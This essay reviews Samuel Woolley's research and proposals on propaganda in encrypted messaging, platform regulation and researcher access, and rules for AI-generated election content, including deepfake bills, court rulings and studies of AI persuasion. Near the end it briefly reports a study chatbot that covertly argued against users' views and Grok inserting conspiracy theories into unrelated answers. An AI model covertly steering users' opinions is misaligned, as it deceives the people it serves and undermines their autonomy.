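With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company that carries it. In *Encrypted messaging apps are the future of propaganda*, published by Brookings in May 2020, Woolley warned that propagandists were moving to apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Before that year's election, political messages full of conspiracy theories flooded WhatsApp groups among Latinos in Florida and South Asians in North Carolina. Recipients often trust such messages because someone they know forwarded them.

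Woolley has consistently opposed weakening encryption to counter disinformation on messaging apps. In *Countering disinformation and protecting democratic communication on encrypted messaging applications*, Gursky and Woolley (2021) reject "backdoors", which would let the authorities read messages, because nobody has shown how to build one that malicious actors could not also exploit. They point out that downloads of Signal, an encrypted app, rose sharply in Hong Kong during Beijing's crackdown. They also criticise the EARN IT Act, a US bill against child sexual exploitation, because it would discourage companies from using encryption by holding them responsible for illegal content they cannot read.

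Gursky and Woolley suggest working with message metadata, which apps usually leave unencrypted even when they encrypt the content. They compare it to the names and postmark on an envelope. In April 2020 WhatsApp used metadata to restrict the forwarding of messages that had already spread widely, and claimed a 70 per cent fall in viral messaging. Gursky and Woolley think this is promising but want outside evaluations, because Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, disclosed too little for anyone to check the figure. They also worry that companies will impose such limits and treat the problem as solved. Privacy advocates worry about using metadata because records of who contacts whom, and how often, can reveal a great deal even if nobody reads the messages.

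Gursky and Woolley also want researchers and journalists to have access to the apps' public channels. Propagandists who want a mass audience need groups that anyone can join, including researchers. A team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil already collects material from public WhatsApp groups. Gursky and Woolley imagine software that detects when a viral screenshot on Twitter comes from a messaging app and matches it to a public group. Investigators could then examine the group's administrators and their links to private chats. That last step goes well beyond public material and ought to require a court order or a similar check.

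Their other main proposal is to apply disclosure rules for political advertising to "influence farms" that organise on these apps. This would be hard to enforce because regulators cannot see private messages and would have to find the payments behind them.

Their brief also treats Telegram as more private than it is. Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only in optional "secret chats", so the company can read ordinary conversations and could act against manipulation there without weakening encryption. Smaller, private conversations also reduce the reach of extremist content, as Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out in Marketplace's *Are pro-Trump extremists' messages more dangerous if they're encrypted?* Forwarding limits add to this benefit by keeping conversations small.

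Woolley held to this position in *Covert Campaigns*, a 2024 report with Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat and Inga Trauthig. Its publisher, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the report recommends ways for platforms, policymakers and researchers to reduce voter manipulation without undermining end-to-end encryption. European policy has been moving in another direction. MediaWell's *Extreme speech in encrypted messaging* describes a commitment to produce a technology roadmap by 2026 that would identify ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data.

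### Germany, the EU and enforceable access

Germany had just passed its Network Enforcement Act when Woolley and Monaco called German policy "heavy-handed" in 2017. The act gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful posts and set fines of up to €50 million for failing to comply. Critics feared that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe. Woolley spoke more favourably of Germany in 2020, but he did not name a law or explain why his view had softened.

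By August 2021 he was more critical again. In *An agenda for US-EU cooperation on Big Tech regulation*, published by Brookings, he and Dominika Hajdu of GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, noted complaints that the German act was rushed and flawed. They also noted that France's high court had struck down most of a similar law. They wanted governments to gather evidence before legislating, and asked the new EU-US Trade and Technology Council to map online manipulation: how much there was, how fast it spread, who spread it, what part algorithms played and how platforms responded.

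They also wanted independent experts to audit the platforms' efforts in every country where they operate. Facebook claimed at the time that its AI detected 95 per cent of the hate speech it removed, but that figure did not measure how much it missed. Governments and platforms would pay for the audits through a joint fund, which would need strong safeguards to keep the auditors independent of the companies paying them. Compulsory reporting also faces a constitutional obstacle in the United States, where a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

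Woolley and Hajdu predicted that the success of the EU's Digital Services Act, then a proposal, would depend on broad access to platform data. The act now requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that is not public. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. These conditions address the privacy objection far better than Woolley's 2020 demand did, and the companies no longer decide who qualifies.

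The European Commission has begun to enforce the rules. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

American researchers have no comparable federal right. A House subcommittee examined the problem in September 2021 at a hearing called *The Disinformation Black Box*, but a later Senate bill to require access did not pass. The political climate has since become more hostile. In December 2024 Congress closed the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office for countering foreign propaganda, after a committee investigation that a speaker at a 2025 House hearing called its "exposure". In *Censorship-Industrial Complex*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Jankowicz (2025) argued that accusations of a vast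 censorship network were themselves meant to suppress speech and obstruct research. The European route is of limited use for Woolley's work on American elections because applicants for non-public data must be studying risks within the EU.

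## How should AI-generated political content be regulated?

Woolley studied generative AI as he had studied bots, by asking people in politics how they used it. Between January and April 2024, he and three colleagues interviewed campaign professionals for Martin, Jackson and colleagues' *Political Machines* (2024), a University of Texas report. According to Hendrix's *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (2024), they spoke to eight Democratic consultants, four Republican consultants, three sellers of political AI tools, a candidate, a digital organiser and four outside experts. These 21 interviews can show what some campaigns were trying, but they can't establish how common those uses were.

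### What campaigns were doing in 2024

Campaigns mostly used AI where voters could not see it. Jackson and Martin's *Forget Deepfakes* (2024) reports that analysts were already uploading spreadsheets to tools such as ChatGPT for a first look at their data. It argues that the press had paid too much attention to fake videos and too little to software that collects and summarises what voters say.

Their main example was Ashley, an AI program that telephoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania. The campaign could record and transcribe every call, then use AI to condense the transcripts into a short list of points. Daniels said that a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023, and that Ashley cost much less and could ask open-ended questions. Ashley had a robotic voice and told people it was an AI. Its longest conversation lasted about three minutes.

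Interviewees also valued AI for targeting small groups of voters on local issues, and said developers could tailor it to address minorities in their own languages and with cultural nuance. But Jackson and Martin point out that researchers still disagree about how well such targeting works, and two Democratic consultants told them that many existing tools were poor.

Most interviewees said they followed unwritten rules. They would not use AI to spread falsehoods or mislead people about how to vote, and they would make clear when voters were dealing with a machine. They disagreed about details such as avatars that could speak for busy candidates, which some looked forward to and others thought misleading. Staff on federal campaigns were reluctant to use AI to talk to voters and were watching state and local races to see what worked. Nobody admitted to manipulating voters with AI, but most worried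 that their opponents would. A Democratic consultant identified as Craig predicted that "the really extremely bad stuff is coming in 2026".

### Punishing harmful uses

Woolley and Inga Trauthig (2024) turned these findings into policy proposals that July in *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, an article in the online magazine Lawfare. They argued that the unwritten rules would fail because they were vague, carried no penalties and got in the way of winning. They wanted lawmakers to penalise voter suppression, fraud, defamation and incitement to violence, whatever tools people used, rather than ban AI from politics. Regulators could then leave partisan falsehoods alone and concentrate on clearly illegal conduct.

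A case from that year shows how hard this can be. Before New Hampshire's January primary, voters received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Prosecutors charged Steve Kramer, the consultant responsible, with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Jackson and Martin cited the charges as a low-tech response to a high-tech problem, but a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. The FCC had more success, fining him $6 million under its rules against falsifying caller ID, which also apply whether or not AI is used. A law against AI fakes might not have changed the verdict, since the jury also acquitted him of impersonating a candidate.

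After the calls, the FCC banned AI-generated voices in robocalls made without the recipient's consent. It then proposed that radio and television stations disclose AI content in political advertisements. Sean Cooksey, by then the FEC's chair, objected that this would undermine his agency's role as the main enforcer of campaign law. Woolley and Trauthig wanted the two agencies to update their rules together, with the president and the courts settling questions of jurisdiction if necessary. The agencies had a practical reason to cooperate, because the FCC's proposal would have required a notice on a television advertisement but not on the same video online.

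The agencies did not produce a joint rule. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new AI rules and said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied to any technology. This follows Woolley and Trauthig's principle, but the ban is narrow. Apart from fraudulent fundraising, it mainly covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent, so an independent group could still publish a fake video of a candidate.

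Woolley and Trauthig also want campaigns to disclose when they use AI to collect and analyse data, the most common use their interviewees described. They do not say who should receive this information. A voter gains little from learning that a consultant put a spreadsheet into ChatGPT, but someone talking to Ashley has good reason to know that the campaign will keep a transcript. Jackson and Martin suggest a federal privacy law covering campaigns and political action committees, which seems better because it would limit what campaigns can do with the transcript. Consultants would probably resist either measure. The 200 political consultants covered in the AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) agreed that campaigns should disclose AI-generated content but broadly accepted using AI to work with data.

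Woolley and Trauthig also called for rules on AI in fundraising, though they expected little progress because both parties find it useful. The case for such rules is stronger now. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The National Republican Senatorial Committee already uses AI to identify new small donors, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Woolley and Trauthig did not draft a rule, but requiring fundraising bots to identify themselves would fit their other proposals.

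### Two bills in Congress

Woolley and Trauthig endorsed two bipartisan bills. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a disclaimer on political advertisements that AI has substantially generated, with an exception for minor changes such as cropping or colour editing. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban certain fakes.

According to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*, a Senate committee advanced both bills in 2024 despite objections from its senior Republican, Deb Fischer. On 31 July, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, but Fischer blocked it, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024).

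Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced a new version of the disclaimer bill in July 2026. It would set civil penalties and direct the FEC to write rules and report on compliance, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026). The House referred it to committee.

Klobuchar, the Republican Josh Hawley and three other senators reintroduced the ban in March 2025. The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) would prohibit anyone from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. A fake counts as deceptive if it would make a reasonable person believe that someone said or did something they did not, or give that person a fundamentally different impression than the original would. The bill exempts satire and parody, as well as news coverage that makes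 the doubts about the material clear. Candidates could ask a court to stop distribution and sue for damages, but would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Rules Committee on 31 March 2025. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House version in September 2025, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

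The ban fits only partly with Woolley's view that the law should target harmful uses rather than tools. It does target deception, and a court would have to decide whether a candidate really said something, which is easier than deciding whether a political claim is true. But the ban covers only fakes made with AI, so a campaign could deceive voters just as badly by hiring an impersonator or splicing a recording by hand without breaking this law. It also covers only fakes of candidates, so a fake video of an election official announcing the wrong polling date would be legal under the bill, even though this is the kind of voter suppression Woolley and Trauthig most wanted to punish.

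A bill from Senator Jeff Merkley comes closer to their aim. According to his office's *FAIR Elections Act 119th Summary*, it would ban knowingly distributing false AI-generated election content in order to stop someone from voting. It too covers only AI-generated content, and Congress could drop that limit without weakening the rule.

The disclaimer bill departs further from Woolley's principle. He argued for labelling bots because they hide something, but the bill would put a notice even on an obviously animated joke or a computer-made landscape, neither of which deceives anyone about who is speaking.

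### Free speech and the state laws

Fischer told the Senate that the disclaimer bill repeated the faults of the Honest Ads Act and would burden free speech. Klobuchar replied that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. To show why voters needed a label, she cited a parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had just shared on X, which used AI to imitate Harris's voice.

The video's creator, Christopher Kohls, soon became the main challenger of state deepfake laws. In September 2024, California banned deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election and required labels on satire. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later. He found that it restricted too much protected speech and that the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. He also noted that people could already sue for defamation and other established wrongs,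 which is close to Woolley and Trauthig's approach. In August 2025, he struck down the law for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused in January 2025 to block the state's deepfake law while his case went ahead, partly because the law did not appear to cover his clearly labelled parodies. The decision did not settle whether the law was constitutional.

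The federal ban is less vulnerable in court than California's because it exempts parody without requiring a label. It would still limit political speech, and judges could ask why defamation law is not enough. The disclaimer bill would probably survive a legal challenge if the notice were short, but parodists would have to include the notice, as Klobuchar intended.

States have continued to legislate. In July 2024, Klobuchar counted 18 states with laws on AI in elections, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* counts at least 29 in 2026 that restrict AI in campaign advertisements. Texas, where Woolley did much of this research, has not adopted a new disclosure requirement. The state House passed one in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

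Most state laws require disclosure, but disclosure may not prevent much harm. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told The Express Tribune (2026) that research suggests disclaimers do not stop false advertisements from persuading people. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers who know a clip is synthetic may still feel negatively about the person in it. Labels still give voters information they may want, but lawmakers should not expect labels to undo the effects of a smear.

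### Were the fears exaggerated?

Even a modest burden on speech is hard to justify if AI fakes barely affect elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the 2024 elections to argue that their effect is small. It argues that changing many people's minds and reaching the right people are both hard, and that tailoring messages with AI adds little. Social, economic and personal circumstances, it says, matter far more to how people vote.

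Other accounts of 2024 largely agree. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that AI had turned out "not to be necessary to mislead voters", because older tricks worked well enough. The unwritten rules mostly held in that one election, and Jackson and Harper (2025) found in *Promise and Peril* that campaigns were responsible for little of the misuse.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) gave a count for the midterms more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with Republicans. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026).

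These figures support Woolley and Trauthig's warning about self-regulation. They are weaker evidence of deception, because some of the advertisements simply used AI in place of stock footage. An advertisement attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, falls between that use and outright deception. PolitiFact found that it used fake clips of him reading his real social media posts aloud. The federal ban could cover the advertisement if a reasonable viewer would think he had really recorded the clips, even though he wrote the words.

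Heavy spending also doesn't show that the advertisements won votes. The persuasion research is more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in an experiment with 3,160 people that a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. *Don't Panic Yet* overstated how hard persuasion is, at least once someone is willing to talk. Getting voters to talk is still hard, as Ashley's three-minute record suggests.

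The experiments also expose a weakness in Woolley's preference for disclosure. The chatbot that moved people by 21 points did not hide what it was doing. A law requiring campaign bots to identify themselves would protect voters from being tricked, but a bot that argues better than human volunteers could still persuade them.

### Three slower dangers

Woolley accepted that 2024 had not been the disaster many predicted. In their Journal of Democracy essay *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) turned to longer-term harms. On 9 October 2025, they published a Guardian article on AI's threat to elections and recorded a podcast about the essay, Review of Democracy's *Will AI Crack the Foundations of Democracy?* (2025).

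In the essay, which also appeared in Spanish as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), Jackson and Woolley granted that AI makes misleading content cheap to produce. But they argued that the internet was already full of such content, and that persuading people of what they already believe doesn't require advanced technology. They expected the serious damage to take years or decades and to depend on how governments and companies chose to use AI.

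Jackson and Woolley worry that politicians will use AI to replace contact with the public. Officials might consult simulated voters instead of real ones, or rely on summaries and lose the arguments through which people change their minds. Public consultations are already easy to corrupt. When the FCC asked for comments on repealing net neutrality in 2017, it received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts created by telecommunications companies, and another third came from a single student. Jackson and Woolley contrast this with an experiment in which 500 American voters met to discuss divisive issues and moved closer together.

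A company called Convos sends mass texts that invite voters to chat with an AI trained on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Few of those voters would otherwise have spoken to the candidate, so the chatbot may add contact rather than replace it. Daniels thought her platform might have been very different if she had been able to use this technology to listen to voters in earlier campaigns. The danger of AI replacing human contact is greater in government, where an agency can close the office that people used to visit.

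Jackson and Woolley also fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power. They argue that rich people have tolerated demands for redistribution partly because they needed educated workers, and would be less tolerant if machines could do the work. The AI industry is already spending money on elections. American Mission, a political action committee that supports AI, spent about $747,000 on Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober through late February 2026. That was nearly half of all advertising on his behalf in the primary, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. This spending is better evidence of political influence than of the wider economic change they predict.

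Their remaining concern is that AI summaries take readers and revenue from the news sites whose reporting they use, while a few companies gain control over what chatbots tell people. They cite Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, whose answers to unrelated questions included conspiracy theories about "white genocide", and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about hidden bias. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on a policy whenever it came up, but over eight weeks this moved opinion by only 1 percentage point. A company with a billion users might still find that shift useful in a close election, and the study does not address the loss of local reporters.

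In the essay, Jackson and Woolley propose broad remedies. They want governments to adopt AI more slowly, as Pennsylvania did with a pilot for state employees, and to make audits for risks and human rights standard practice. They also want tax and labour policy to reduce inequality, and public money, philanthropy and citizens' initiatives to support news. They think politicians have enough ideas but lack the will to act. They may be right, but they do not say which taxes to raise or how to fund newspapers without giving governments influence over them.

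One of its technical arguments is already out of date. Jackson and Woolley suggested that AI companies might run short of human writing to train on, and they doubted that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would solve this. They cited a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that such models overthought easy problems and gave up on hard ones. But in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

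The essay argues for slower adoption partly on the grounds that AI is crude and of uncertain use, so this remedy depends more than the others on doubts about AI's abilities. The better reason for going slowly is that people denied a benefit need to know why and have someone to appeal to, however capable the software is. Audits serve the same purpose. The case for tax and labour policy becomes stronger as AI improves, since more capable systems can replace more workers. The case for supporting news does not depend on AI being weak at reasoning either, but it is no longer certain that AI companies will need healthy publishers for their training data.

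Woolley has continued to insist that people can choose how to use AI. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) compare Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and criticise other scholars for assuming that AI's spread is inevitable and its effects transformative. They find that political elites have adopted generative AI for propaganda unevenly across these countries, so national laws and institutions could make a difference.
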